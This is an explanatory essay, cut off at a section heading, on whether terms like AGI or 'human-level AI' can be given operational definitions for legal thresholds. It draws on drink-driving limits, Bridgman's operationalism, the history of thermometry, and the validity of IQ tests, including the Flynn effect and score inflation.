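# Can "human-level" or "general intelligence" be operationalized for AI policy thresholds?

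## What is an operational definition, and why does a policy threshold need one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a label for AI with broad abilities at or above human level, unlike a system that does one job, such as playing chess. "Human-level AI" is a looser phrase for much the same idea. Both terms have spread from research into contracts, company policies and proposals for law, where money, duties or restrictions can depend on whether such a system exists. Neither term has a settled meaning. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review by the Institute for Law & AI, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. The institute judges that people use "AGI", "human-level AI" and "strong AI" inconsistently, and often interchangeably.

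A vague term may not do much harm in ordinary debate. The Institute for Law & AI points out that "the environment" is also vague, and environmental policy still functions. The institute thinks the word AGI is useful even to people who doubt that anyone will build it soon, because many leading labs say AGI is their goal and the public can hold them to account for that.

An *operational definition* specifies the procedure for deciding whether, or how far, a term applies. A policy threshold needs one because people have to apply it to particular cases. Suppose a law required a licence for training any "human-level" model. A developer would have to know, preferably before training began, whether the next model needed one. An inspector who thought a developer had cheated would have to prove it, and a judge would have to settle any dispute between them. None of them could do this with the phrase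 "human-level" alone.

A recent Japanese case shows how a rule works without an operational definition. The country's law on dangerous driving covered driving so fast "that it is exceedingly difficult for the person to control the motor vehicle", but gave no figure (*Act on Punishment of Acts Inflicting Death or Injury on Others*, 2013, Japanese Law Translation). In 2021, a teenager in Oita drove at 194 km/h on a road with a 60 km/h limit, hit a turning car and killed its driver. The trial court found this to be dangerous driving and imposed an eight-year sentence. According to the legal scholar Masahide Maeda's *危険運転致死罪における「進行を制御することが困難な高速度」* (前田雅英, 2026), the Fukuoka High Court held in January 2026 that the speed did not meet the statutory wording, and reduced the sentence to four and a half years for negligent driving. Prosecutors have taken the case to the Supreme Court.

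*Japan Enacts Bill for Dangerous Driving Numerical Standards* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that prosecutors and judges had been deciding dangerous-driving cases inconsistently for some time. In June 2026, Japan's parliament added numerical thresholds to the law. A driver who kills or injures someone now faces the dangerous-driving charge as a matter of course if they were going more than 50 km/h over the limit on an ordinary road or had at least 0.5 milligrams of alcohol per litre of breath.

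### The five parts of a threshold

A threshold is the point at which a duty, right or restriction begins. Drafters of a workable threshold must specify the target, the indicator, the cut-off, the consequence and the body that decides. The alcohol limit for drivers is a useful example because all five are easy to identify.

The *target* is what the rule is ultimately about, which in drink-driving law is people too drunk to drive safely. A police officer cannot observe this directly, because impairment affects attention, reaction time and judgement, and most drunk journeys end without a crash that would reveal it. Legislators therefore pick an *indicator*, a quantity that someone can measure in the target's place, such as the concentration of alcohol in blood or breath.

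The *cut-off* is the value of the indicator at which the rule takes effect. In the United States, the drink-driving cut-off is 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood in every state except Utah, where it is 0.05, according to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. Evidence narrows the choice of cut-off but does not settle it. In Virginia Beach, researchers working for NHTSA compared more than 3,000 drivers who had crashed with about 6,000 who had not, matched by place, day of the week and hour. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Compton and Berning, 2015) reports that the risk of a crash was double that of a sober driver at 0.05, about four times as high at 0.08 and twelve times as high at 0.15.

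Legislatures have drawn the line at several defensible places on that slope. American states began as high as 0.15, and many stayed at 0.10 for years. It took until 2005 for all of them to reach 0.08, after the Department of Transportation made it a condition of some highway money, according to IIHS's *Utah's stricter alcohol limit linked to lasting drop in alcohol-related crashes* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit research body, favours 0.05 and argues that crash risk jumps there. Singapore's home ministry went further and proposed a cut from 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres (the same 0.08) to 30, as Sun (2026) reported in July in *Lower alcohol limits, jail for first-time drink-driving offenders proposed*. By early August parliament had voted for lower limits, according to CNA's *Law passed to lower drink-driving limits, impose harsher penalties for dangerous driving* (2026).

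The *consequence* is what happens when a reading reaches the cut-off, and it should influence where the cut-off is set. British Columbia imposed a three-day licence suspension for readings between 0.05 and 0.08. In Japan, a driver who has killed or hurt someone and whose reading reaches the new cut-off, about 0.10 in the American unit, can face up to 20 years in prison, compared with at most seven for negligent driving.

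A numerical limit can also change *the body that decides* whether a case meets the condition. Under Japan's old wording, a prosecutor and then a judge each formed an opinion about a drive they had not seen. With a number, an officer with a breath tester makes a good part of the decision. In News On Japan's *Japan Introduces Stricter Penalties for Drunk Driving*, Shinichi Izumi, who runs traffic policing at a station in Osaka Prefecture, said that having the figure "makes it easier for officers at the scene". The limit only helps if officers enforce it. Scotland lowered its limit from 0.08 to 0.05 in 2014 with no special enforcement, and NHTSA cites research that found no change in crashes, injuries or deaths.

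### False alarms and misses

Because the indicator is not the target, any cut-off will sometimes give the wrong answer. A *false alarm* occurs when the threshold is met but the target is absent. For example, a practised drinker might test at 0.08 at a checkpoint but drive no worse than when sober. That driver would still be guilty under American "per se" laws, which make the reading itself the crime, even for a driver who does not appear drunk.

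A *miss* occurs when the target is present but the threshold is not met. In 2026, two Japanese reporters drove a simulator sober, without an accident, and then again after drinking. The man, at 0.25 milligrams per litre of breath, ran into the vehicle ahead soon after starting. The woman, at 0.21, sped and repeatedly hit other cars. News On Japan notes that both readings were about half of Japan's new threshold. Converted at the ratio in the Japanese law, they are roughly 0.05 and 0.04 grams per decilitre, so the American limit of 0.08 would also have missed them. A simulator test of two reporters can't show how common such misses are, though NHTSA also cites laboratory studies that found impairment below 0.08.

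Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In Virginia Beach, drug-free drivers who had drunk alcohol but tested below 0.05 crashed no more often than sober drivers, though the sample was small enough that their odds of crashing could have been up to 29 per cent higher. A limit of 0.03 will therefore catch more impaired drivers, but also some who posed little or no extra danger.

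Lawyers call a definition overinclusive if it produces too many false alarms and underinclusive if it produces too many misses. The legal researcher Jonas Schuett argues that a legal definition should be neither, and that it should also be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. The Institute for Law & AI, which cites his criteria, says there may be trade-offs among them. A single number, for example, is precise and practicable but is bound to be over- or underinclusive for someone.

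### Detecting a thing and defining it

In one sense, to *operationalize* a term is to choose a procedure for detecting what it refers to. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, gives the textbook example of a researcher who can't measure anger directly, so measures loudness of voice or blood pressure instead and takes that as the operational definition of anger. The researcher can still believe that anger is more than a loud voice, and can drop the measure if cheerful people turn out to shout too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), the philosopher Uljana Feest interprets working psychologists' operational definitions similarly, as partial and temporary statements of what scientists would count as evidence.

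*Operationalism*, which the physicist Percy Bridgman put forward in 1927, is the much stronger claim that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Donald Gillies with the point that any method of measurement would then be valid automatically. In 2013 the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended a limit of 0.05 on the ground that drivers at that level already have poorer depth perception and slower reactions. If "impaired" simply meant 0.08 or above, that argument would have made no sense, because no driver below 0.08 could be impaired.

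Japan's legislators adopted a numerical alcohol limit for dangerous driving without treating the number as the full definition of impairment. The advisory council that proposed 0.5 milligrams based it on data about when drivers' attention and vigilance deteriorate, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government to broaden definitions of dangerous driving* (2025), so the figure was tied to impairment from the start. Parliament also kept the old alcohol wording, which lets prosecutors bring the heavier charge against someone under 0.5 whose drinking made normal driving difficult. Courts therefore don't have to decide whether a driver who reached the limit was impaired, but they face the same uncertainty as before about drivers below it.

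### How an indicator earns trust, and loses it

Psychologists use the term *construct* for something they want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as anger or intelligence. They assess a measure's reliability separately from its construct validity. *Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result: a breath tester is reliable if it gives the same figure when the same driver blows twice within a minute. Japan's old speed wording had poor reliability, since two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same drive. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. For example, the crash figures from Virginia Beach give a legislator grounds for reading a blood-alcohol level as a measure of impairment.

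A measure can be easy to check without tracking what a law is meant to target. The Virginia Beach researchers also tested drivers for THC, the main psychoactive substance in marijuana. Drivers who tested positive had 1.25 times the odds of a crash. That figure fell to 1.05 after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and ethnicity, and to 1.00, or no difference, after they also adjusted for alcohol. Marijuana does impair divided attention and lane-keeping in experiments, but Compton and Berning warn that a positive test does not necessarily indicate current impairment, and that some drugs remain detectable for days or weeks. A law that punished every positive result would be easy to check, but it would punish many drivers who were not impaired.

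Validity can also decline after a rule takes effect. According to *Goodhart's law*, an indicator tends to stop tracking its target once people gain or suffer by it. If schools pay teachers by exam results, for example, teachers will drill students on past papers, and marks will rise faster than knowledge. The alcohol limit mostly avoids this problem because, short of refusing the test, drivers can do little to lower the reading except drink less or wait, which is what legislators wanted.

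The diplomats behind the Outer Space Treaty of the late 1960s wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, so they banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send a nuclear weapon through space without technically putting it in orbit. The Institute for Law & AI offers this as a case of "governance misspecification", in which a legal term stands in for a goal but no longer serves it. This can happen without anyone looking for a loophole. In the 1990s, American export controls set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips kept getting faster, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade.

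"AGI" and "human-level AI" are vague terms. The question for any measurable replacement is what it keeps of the original term, what it loses, and whether the loss matters for the decision at hand. A blood-alcohol limit ignores differences between drinkers. Few people would mind that for a three-day suspension, but with long prison sentences at stake, Japan's legislators worried enough about drivers the limit would miss to keep the vague wording alongside it. Traffic lawmakers can check such arguments against crash records. Nobody has records of thousands of disasters caused by human-level AI to compare with thousands of uneventful cases, so anyone who proposes an indicator for it will have to justify it in some other way.

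## What happened when scientists defined concepts by how they are measured?

Percy Bridgman, the physicist behind operationalism, had a practical reason to worry about measurement. In his Harvard laboratory, he put materials under pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him had reached, and every existing gauge broke down at those pressures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had to devise one new gauge after another as he broke his own records. Each time, he had to decide what would count as measuring a pressure before he could say how high it was.

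His other worry came from Einstein. Physicists had assumed that two events either happen at the same time or don't. Einstein asked how anyone would find out. You can just look if both events happen in front of you, but if they are far apart you need a procedure, and Einstein's was to check whether light from the two events reaches the midpoint together. Suppose lightning strikes both ends of a railway platform, and the two flashes reach a guard in the middle at the same moment. A passenger in the middle of a moving train, who was passing the guard as the lightning struck, is travelling towards one flash and away from the other, so she sees the one ahead of her first. Light has the same speed for both of them, so the guard must conclude that the strikes were simultaneous and the passenger that they were not, though neither has made a mistake.

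Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, argued that physicists could have prepared for relativity without any new experiment. Newton had declined to define time because everyone knew what it was. If physicists had asked which procedure decides whether distant events are simultaneous, they would have noticed that it involves an observer and allowed that the answer might depend on how the observer moves. To prevent another such shock, Bridgman proposed operationalism, the view that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

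### Two ways to measure a tram

Bridgman applied the idea to length. To measure a house, you lay a rod along it end over end and count the rod lengths. To measure a moving tram, you can jump aboard with a metre stick and do the same, but this won't work for a star or a fast particle. Einstein's procedure used observers with synchronised clocks standing all along the track. The two who are level with the ends of the tram at a given instant mark their positions, and someone measures the distance between the marks.

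The two procedures give the same length for a tram at rest. As the tram speeds up, the length measured with the stick on board stays the same, while the distance between the marks shrinks. For a ten-metre tram in city traffic, the difference is far smaller than an atom. At 87 per cent of the speed of light, the distance between the marks is about half the length measured on board.

Strictly, then, Bridgman thought these were two concepts with one name. He said the same of surveying, where people switch from rods to sight lines. This replaces "tactual" length with "optical" length, and the only justification for keeping one word is that nobody has detected a difference between the results. Nobody can make that comparison for remote stars. The diameter of the electron is a worse case, because physicists got their figure by solving the equations of electrodynamics. They did not know whether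 those equations held at so small a scale, and to find out they would have had to measure lengths that they could only get from the equations.

Bridgman worried that people apply a word to new cases without noticing that the procedure for measuring it has changed. "Our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff", he wrote in 1959. The same worry applies to "human-level", because a test that psychologists developed on people may not measure the same thing in a machine, even if both get a score on the same scale.

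### Hunger as hours without food

Physicists mostly went on as before, but psychologists took up the idea eagerly. In 1935 Stanley Smith Stevens, a young psychologist at Harvard, called for a "revolution that will put an end to the possibility of revolutions" in his field. Verhaegh's *Psychological operationisms at Harvard* explains that Stevens wanted psychologists to define every concept by public, repeatable operations, so that they would stop using words like "experience" and "sensation" to mean different things. The psychologist Sigmund Koch recalled that within a few years virtually everyone in the field was some kind of operationist.

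Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats at Berkeley, treated hunger as the time since the last feeding. He didn't deny that hunger was a feeling, but he needed something he could control and another laboratory could set to the same value. Stevens also suggested settling disputes by going back to what observers can agree on. Two observers who can't agree whether a man is angry might agree that he is violent, or at least that he moved suddenly, and build up again from there.

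Operational thinking could also expose an unsupported claim. Fechner's law, a classic formula in the study of perception, was supposed to give the strength of a sensation from the size of the stimulus. In 1930 the psychologist H. M. Johnson pointed out that the formula yields a number calculated from the stimulus, a threshold and a constant. Showing that this number is also the strength of a felt sensation would require measuring the sensation independently and finding that the two match.

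Verhaegh also observes, from the Harvard archives, that Stevens's colleagues mostly used operationism to justify the psychology they already did and to attack rival schools. B. F. Skinner, for instance, redefined a reflex as an observed correlation between a stimulus and a response. This suited his behaviourism because it removed the older idea that a reflex is involuntary or unconscious. Researchers who agree that a term needs an operational definition can still disagree about which one to use, and choosing one settles part of the substantive dispute.

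### Do concepts multiply with every instrument?

Green traces this complaint to a 1928 paper by L. J. Russell. If ruler length and triangulated length are different concepts, their agreement is no more significant than a thermometer in someone's mouth and a ruler across their chest both reading 37. It is also unclear where to stop splitting concepts, because two rulers are different instruments, and using the same ruler on two days is two acts of measurement. The philosopher Carl Hempel wrote in 1966 that the result would be an endless and unmanageable number of concepts of length and temperature, whereas science aims to connect a few concepts by general laws.

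The complaint succeeds against Bridgman's original statement, because he had no principled way to say which differences in procedure matter. He did allow two operations to share a name if they agree wherever both can be carried out, but it is unclear why their agreement should matter. Some later psychologists defended "convergent" operationism, which uses several measures of one concept. Green replied in *Operationism again* that this makes sense only if the concept is somehow separate from the operations.

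However, the complaint doesn't prove that measures with the same name measure the same thing. Skinner noted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record* that "I am hungry" could mean "I have not eaten for a long time" or "that food makes my mouth water". Both are fair translations, but they differ in meaning, and someone with a fever might fit one and not the other. Bridgman had good reason to hold that we must demonstrate that different measures capture the same thing.

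### Could a procedure ever be wrong?

If the measurement defines the concept, nobody can improve the measurement. Most people would say that a digital watch keeps better time than a clockwork one. Green observes that this makes sense only if time exists apart from the readings of either watch.

Tolman defined rats' demand for food by how often they would cross an electrified grid to reach a meal after a set number of hours without eating. The number of crossings rose for the first 48 hours, stayed about the same until 96 hours, and then fell. If crossings define hunger, a rat becomes less hungry after four days without food. Green reasonably calls this nonsense. The rats were already running as much as they could after two days, and by the fourth they were weak. Tolman did not believe that their hunger had gone away, but to say so, he needed a concept of hunger that included more than grid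 crossings.

In 1945 the *Psychological Review* asked a panel that included Bridgman what it could mean to improve a test if there is no criterion outside the test. The question was relevant to psychology, where Edwin Boring, another panel member, had once defined intelligence as what the tests test. Bridgman answered that an operation is only the start of a "spiral approximation". The philosopher Herbert Feigl described a long labour of adjustment and redefinition. Both answers are sensible, but they give up the claim that a concept means nothing more than its operations.

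### Words for what a thing would do

Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist, ran into a more technical difficulty. "Soluble" is a *dispositional* term: it describes what a thing would do under a condition that may never arise. The obvious operational definition is that something is soluble if and only if, when put in water, it dissolves. Write S for soluble, W for put in water and D for dissolves:

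S(x) ↔ (W(x) → D(x))

In standard logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. A wooden match that burned up yesterday without ever touching water therefore satisfies the condition "if it is put in water, it dissolves," so the definition classifies it as soluble.

In 1936 Carnap replaced definitions of this sort with what he called reduction sentences:

W(x) → (S(x) ↔ D(x))

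If something is put in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This sentence leaves open every case in which nobody ran the test, so the match no longer counts as soluble, but it doesn't count as insoluble either.

Adding more tests to a concept's definition covers more cases, but it also makes the definition partly a theory. Suppose we decide that a bar near iron filings is a magnet if and only if it attracts them, and that a bar moved through a coil of wire is a magnet if and only if it produces a current. Together, the two rules imply that a bar that attracts filings will also produce a current when moved through a coil, which is a claim about the world that an experiment could refute.

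In 1954, Hempel went further and argued that if tests specify a term's meaning only in part, each term does not need its own test. The theory as a whole only has to connect to observation at some points. He also saw a benefit in incomplete meanings, because a term whose meaning was already complete would leave scientists nothing to discover.

Carnap's difficulty also arises outside logic, because "intelligent" and "dangerous" are dispositional words too. A model may have an ability that nobody has tested it for. A statute can still place untested models above or below the threshold, but legislators would then be choosing who bears the risk, and measurement can't settle that choice.

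### Bridgman's retreat and Feest's defence

Bridgman was soon uncomfortable with what others had made of his idea. Stevens valued operations because they were public, but Bridgman thought that checking and understanding in science were as private as his toothache. By 1936 he was saying privately that he had washed his hands of Stevens. In 1938 he admitted that his statement equating concepts with operations went too far when taken out of context. He said "I have created a Frankenstein" at a conference in 1953, after listening to other speakers discuss operationalism.

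Verhaegh believes Bridgman only ever meant to recommend an attitude, and points out that Bridgman wrote in his 1927 book that our concepts are too hazy for a clean-cut logical analysis. That is a fair reading of the book as a whole, but its most famous sentence is as drastic as the critics said, and Bridgman repeated the idea in other forms. For example, he wrote that a question has meaning only if some operation could answer it.

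Uljana Feest defends the psychologists by arguing that they used operational definitions as provisional tools, and this defence doesn't depend on what Bridgman meant. In an interview with Sutton (2025), *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, she gives the example of implicit memory, which researchers first identified through priming tests. In these tests, people who have recently seen a word may complete a fragment of it more easily, even if they don't remember seeing the word. Psychologists could study this effect without a settled account of what implicit memory is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feest thinks only the second generation of operationists reached a sophisticated version of this approach.

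Green would say that Feest has defended something other than Bridgman's original doctrine. If loudness of voice is only a symptom of anger, then measuring loudness measures anger indirectly, and psychologists are again studying something nobody can observe, as they were before Bridgman. This objection seems right as history, since little of the original doctrine is left, but it is less damaging to the practice. Researchers can use a provisional measure without a theory of meaning, provided they have some way to improve it. How could they improve it without access to the thing they are trying to measure?

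### Thermometers with nothing to check them against

Physicists faced this question with temperature. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, reconstructed the episode in a 2004 book, and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives the main figures. Suppose three thermometers, filled with mercury, alcohol and water, are each marked 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, with equal divisions between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. All three are correct at 0 and 100 by definition, but that doesn't settle which is right in between.

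To find out whether mercury expands evenly with temperature, you would plot its volume against the true temperature, but you need a thermometer to measure that. A theory of heat might tell you how mercury expands, but you would need a trustworthy thermometer to test the theory.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He reasoned that the mixture's temperature must be exactly halfway between the two, which was 40 on his scale of 0 to 80. Mercury came closest with 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2, and De Luc declared that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. He had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton rejected that assumption and argued that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated.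 The mineralogist René-Just Haüy's theory implied that they were cooler. Both relied on the idea that heat is a fluid called caloric, which physicists later abandoned.

Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other. He did not try to show that any of them gave the true temperature. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury in one kind of crystal glass read 360.5°C and mercury in ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 of a degree of each other up to about 340°C. The choice of gas mattered, though, since a thermometer filled with a sulphur compound read almost 3 degrees lower than one filled with air near the top of the range.

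Regnault's test was a test of reliability. It relied on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property can't have two values in the same situation. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same situation, at least one is wrong, and you can know this without knowing the true temperature. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that Regnault showed air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, but didn't prove them correct. They might all have been wrong in the same way. Regnault was also lucky to get a clear result. If two types of thermometer had each passed but disagreed with one another, he could not have used his test to choose between them.

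### How measure and concept corrected each other

Chang calls the way out *epistemic iteration*. Scientists adopt a measure they know is imperfect, use it to learn something, and then use what they learned to correct the measure. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, he begins with the human body. People trusted the first liquid-filled tubes, which had no numbers on them, because the liquid rose when the air felt warmer. Later they trusted the tubes over their senses. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then put both in a lukewarm bucket, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. The tube gives a single reading, which shows that sensation is unreliable here.

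The later steps needed more theory. In 1854 William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, defined temperature without mentioning any particular substance. He imagined a perfectly reversible engine that takes in heat Q₁ at one temperature and gives out heat Q₂ at a lower one. The ratio of the two temperatures is then the ratio of the two amounts of heat:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

Nobody can build a perfectly reversible engine, but Thomson's theory implied that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would give this absolute temperature exactly. He and James Joule therefore tested how far real gases depart from the ideal by forcing gas through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would stay at the same temperature, but a real one usually cools a little. They used the cooling to calculate corrections for the air thermometer, none larger than about 0.4 of a degree between 0 and 300°C.

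There was still a circle, because their calculations used air-thermometer readings as if these were already absolute temperatures. In a version from 1887, which NYU's notes credit to Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier, the gas law includes a small correction φ that itself depends on temperature:

pv = (1 − φ)RT, where φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³

Here p is the pressure of the gas, v its volume and R a constant, while p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ the melting point of ice. T and φ each depend on the other. The solution is to use the uncorrected air reading for T, calculate φ, correct the thermometer and repeat. This works because the errors shrink with each round. At 300°C, or about 573 degrees above absolute zero, an error of 0.4 of a degree changes φ by only a fifth of one per cent, and φ is itself about one part in 8,000 at standard pressure, so a second round changes almost nothing.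 Joule and Thomson stopped after one round, but a thorough justification would have to show that the corrections shrink like this for every gas.

Chang thinks definite values of absolute temperature came into being only once somebody had tied the abstract concept to real instruments, rather than existing all along for scientists to discover. This is somewhat like Bridgman's view, except that no single operation was decisive, and each had to fit with other instruments, with theory and with everyday experience of heat. The potter Josiah Wedgwood's temperature scale, based on how much pieces of clay shrank in his kilns, conflicted with that experience. Converted to Fahrenheit, it put one furnace at 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Frederic Daniell could object to the scale without a rival thermometer. It put the melting point of silver at four and a half times the temperature of visible red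 heat, but anyone who had ruined a silver crucible knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red.

Iteration was slow, taking 115 years to get from De Luc's mixtures to the 1887 gas law, and in that time physicists replaced their whole theory of heat. But they had the advantage that ice melted at the same point for De Luc as for Thomson, so each generation could repeat and correct the last one's work. Old and new instruments also usually overlapped over part of their range, and by the end physicists had a theory good enough to predict how large the errors should be.

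Without such advantages, the process may not converge. Chang mentions alchemy as a dead end, and recalls psychiatrists who despaired because each edition of their diagnostic manual changed the categories. Developers replace AI models within months, so a test may be out of date before anyone has learned enough from it to correct it. A company that needs a licence above a certain score would also benefit from a low one, so Goodhart's law would apply to its test results as it never did to Regnault's thermometers.

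## Does an intelligence test measure intelligence, and can a law rely on the score?

In a 1923 article for *The New Republic*, a political magazine, Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. The US Army had tested its recruits during the First World War, and many Americans were alarmed to learn that the average adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen. Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, had already warned the magazine's readers that people easily mistake a test that gives a number for something like a ruler.

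In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, Boring tried to reassure people alarmed by the figure of fourteen. It meant only that scores on these tests stop rising at about that age, while skill and knowledge presumably go on growing. The army had competent surgeons who scored poorly. Boring wished psychologists had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence", because the everyday meaning is much broader. He offered his definition of intelligence as what the tests test as a starting point for later observation to extend. His definition is therefore milder than Bridgman's operationalism and close to the provisional definitions that Uljana Feest defends.

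### One ability or many?

Boring had reason to think the tests measured something, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 from schoolchildren's results in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling musical pitches apart. Every pair correlated positively, from 0.40 for pitch and music to 0.83 for classics and French, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

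Spearman proposed that each result depends partly on a general factor, which he called *g*, and partly on something specific to the subject:

score on test i = λᵢg + sᵢ

Here λᵢ is how strongly test i depends on g, and sᵢ is the specific part. If the specific parts are unrelated, two tests can correlate only through g. When scores and g are on a standard scale, the correlation between tests 1 and 2, r₁₂, is λ₁λ₂, so tests with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. Data from four tests can contradict the theory, which requires r₁₂ × r₃₄ to equal r₁₃ × r₂₄ because both products equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄.

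Spearman's results came fairly close to this pattern. Later psychologists found positive correlations among almost all the mental tests they tried, and researchers have reported a general factor in AI systems' benchmark scores too. But in 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern can appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind has many small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a different handful. Any two tests will share some abilities, and the more they share, the more their scores will correlate. You can't tell from a table of correlations whether Spearman or Thomson was right.

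### What would show that a test is valid?

Checking a test is simple when people agree on what it should predict. An employer who hires packers with a block-stacking test can see whether high scorers pack faster. Intelligence and anxiety have no comparable criterion. For such constructs, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed using the theory around the construct. The theory predicts what the test should and should not correlate with, and each prediction that comes true supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. Cronbach and Meehl called this system of connected laws a *nomological network*, and at least some of its laws must be about things people can observe.

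In their example, scores on a test called X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. A psychologist can use X to predict sweaty palms without any theory. But if she says that X measures proneness to anxiety, a colleague can object that ambitious students would sweat at such news too. She then needs more evidence. X also correlates at 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, and patients with anxiety disorders score higher than other patients. X barely correlates with the students' career aims or social class, which counts against ambition as the explanation.

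A network can eventually lead psychologists to trust a test more than the evidence first used to support it. Alfred Binet's early intelligence scale won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would ask what had misled the teachers. People had similarly come to trust thermometers over their own hands.

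Physicists had exact laws, though, and Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology's laws were crude and only half-explicit. They also saw that people who define a term differently can't rely on the same validation of a test. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes hidden hostility, evidence that supports the test for the second may count against it for the first. Companies that define AGI differently have the same problem. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers ever carried out Cronbach and Meehl's programme, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

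The Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom thinks that even a good network is not enough. In 2004 he, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations might not meet this standard. In a primary school, for example, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Shoe size would pass quite a few of the checks for a reading test, but it doesn't measure reading. To meet the standard, psychologists would have to explain how intelligence produces test answers, which is much harder than collecting correlations.

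### An index, like the Dow Jones

IQ tests may fail Borsboom's standard. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014), a modern defence of Boring, starts from a model called mutualism, in which abilities help each other to grow. For example, a child with a good memory might pick up words quickly, and knowing more words makes it easier to remember what people say. After years of this, children who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so their scores correlate even though no general ability has caused them to.

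In that case g is an *index*, a weighted sum that summarises the scores without causing them, just as the Dow Jones summarises share prices but does not make the economy grow. Looking for a gene or brain region behind g would then be pointless, although specific brain processes could well underlie a component such as working memory.

The choice of subtests would also matter more if g is an index. Replacing one good subtest with another would then change what the total means, whereas if g is a real cause, the test would still measure the same thing. No set of weights for an index is correct in itself, and the best test is the one that best predicts whatever the user cares about, such as success at school or work. Van der Maas and colleagues allow that the total might include the number of books a person owns. They conclude that intelligence, understood as an index, is whatever IQ tests measure,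 though they doubt that "measure" is then the right word.

Their conclusion depends on mutualism being true, and the correlations alone do not establish that, since Spearman's and Thomson's theories explain them too. But a legislator doesn't have to settle the question, because an index can be a good basis for a rule if it predicts what the rule is about, whether or not a single ability lies behind it. The legislator does have to say what the index should predict, and somebody has to check that it does. The same applies to anyone who scores an AI system on a battery of human abilities and calls the total its general intelligence.

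### Scores that rise without the ability

In 1984 James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, reported that Americans who had taken both an old and a new version of an IQ test did better on the old one. Publishers set each version's average at 100 for people tested in a particular year, so the higher scores on the old version meant that the population had improved since it came out. Flynn put the gain at about 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or 3 points a decade. He later found gains in 14 countries, including about 20 points in 30 years among young Dutch men on a test of visual puzzles. Psychologists now call the rise the *Flynn effect*.

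Flynn did not believe that the Dutch had become so much cleverer, because a gain that large would mean that a quarter of the younger generation counted as gifted by the older one's standard, and the Netherlands should have been enjoying an obvious cultural renaissance. He concluded that the tests measure something only weakly linked to intelligence. That may go too far, since better schooling and nutrition could have made some of the gain real. However, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues examined five sets of data in 2004 and found that a rise in the common factors behind the scores could not fully account for the gains. Comparing scores between generations can therefore be misleading even when a test ranks people within each generation sensibly.

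Nobody had tried to produce the Flynn effect, but Kentucky gave its schools a strong reason to raise their scores. From the early 1990s, the state used a new test to reward schools that improved and penalise those that did not. In a 1998 study for the RAND Corporation, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the results with those from a national test that carried no rewards. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test, equivalent to 11 points on an IQ scale, but did not improve on the national test. In fourth-grade mathematics, scores rose by about 0.6 standard deviations over four years on the state test and by less than 0.2 on the national test.

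The two tests didn't cover exactly the same material, so some difference would be reasonable. But Kentucky had modelled its test partly on the national one, and a real improvement in reading of that size should have shown up on both. Koretz calls the excess *score inflation*, and Goodhart's law would lead us to expect it when schools coach children for a test. By Cronbach and Meehl's earlier criterion, a test is still valid if coaching improves children's schoolwork as well as their scores, but it is a poor measure if coaching improves only the scores. Koretz and Barron could apply this check only because there was a second test that nobody had a reason to coach for.

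### Florida's line at 70

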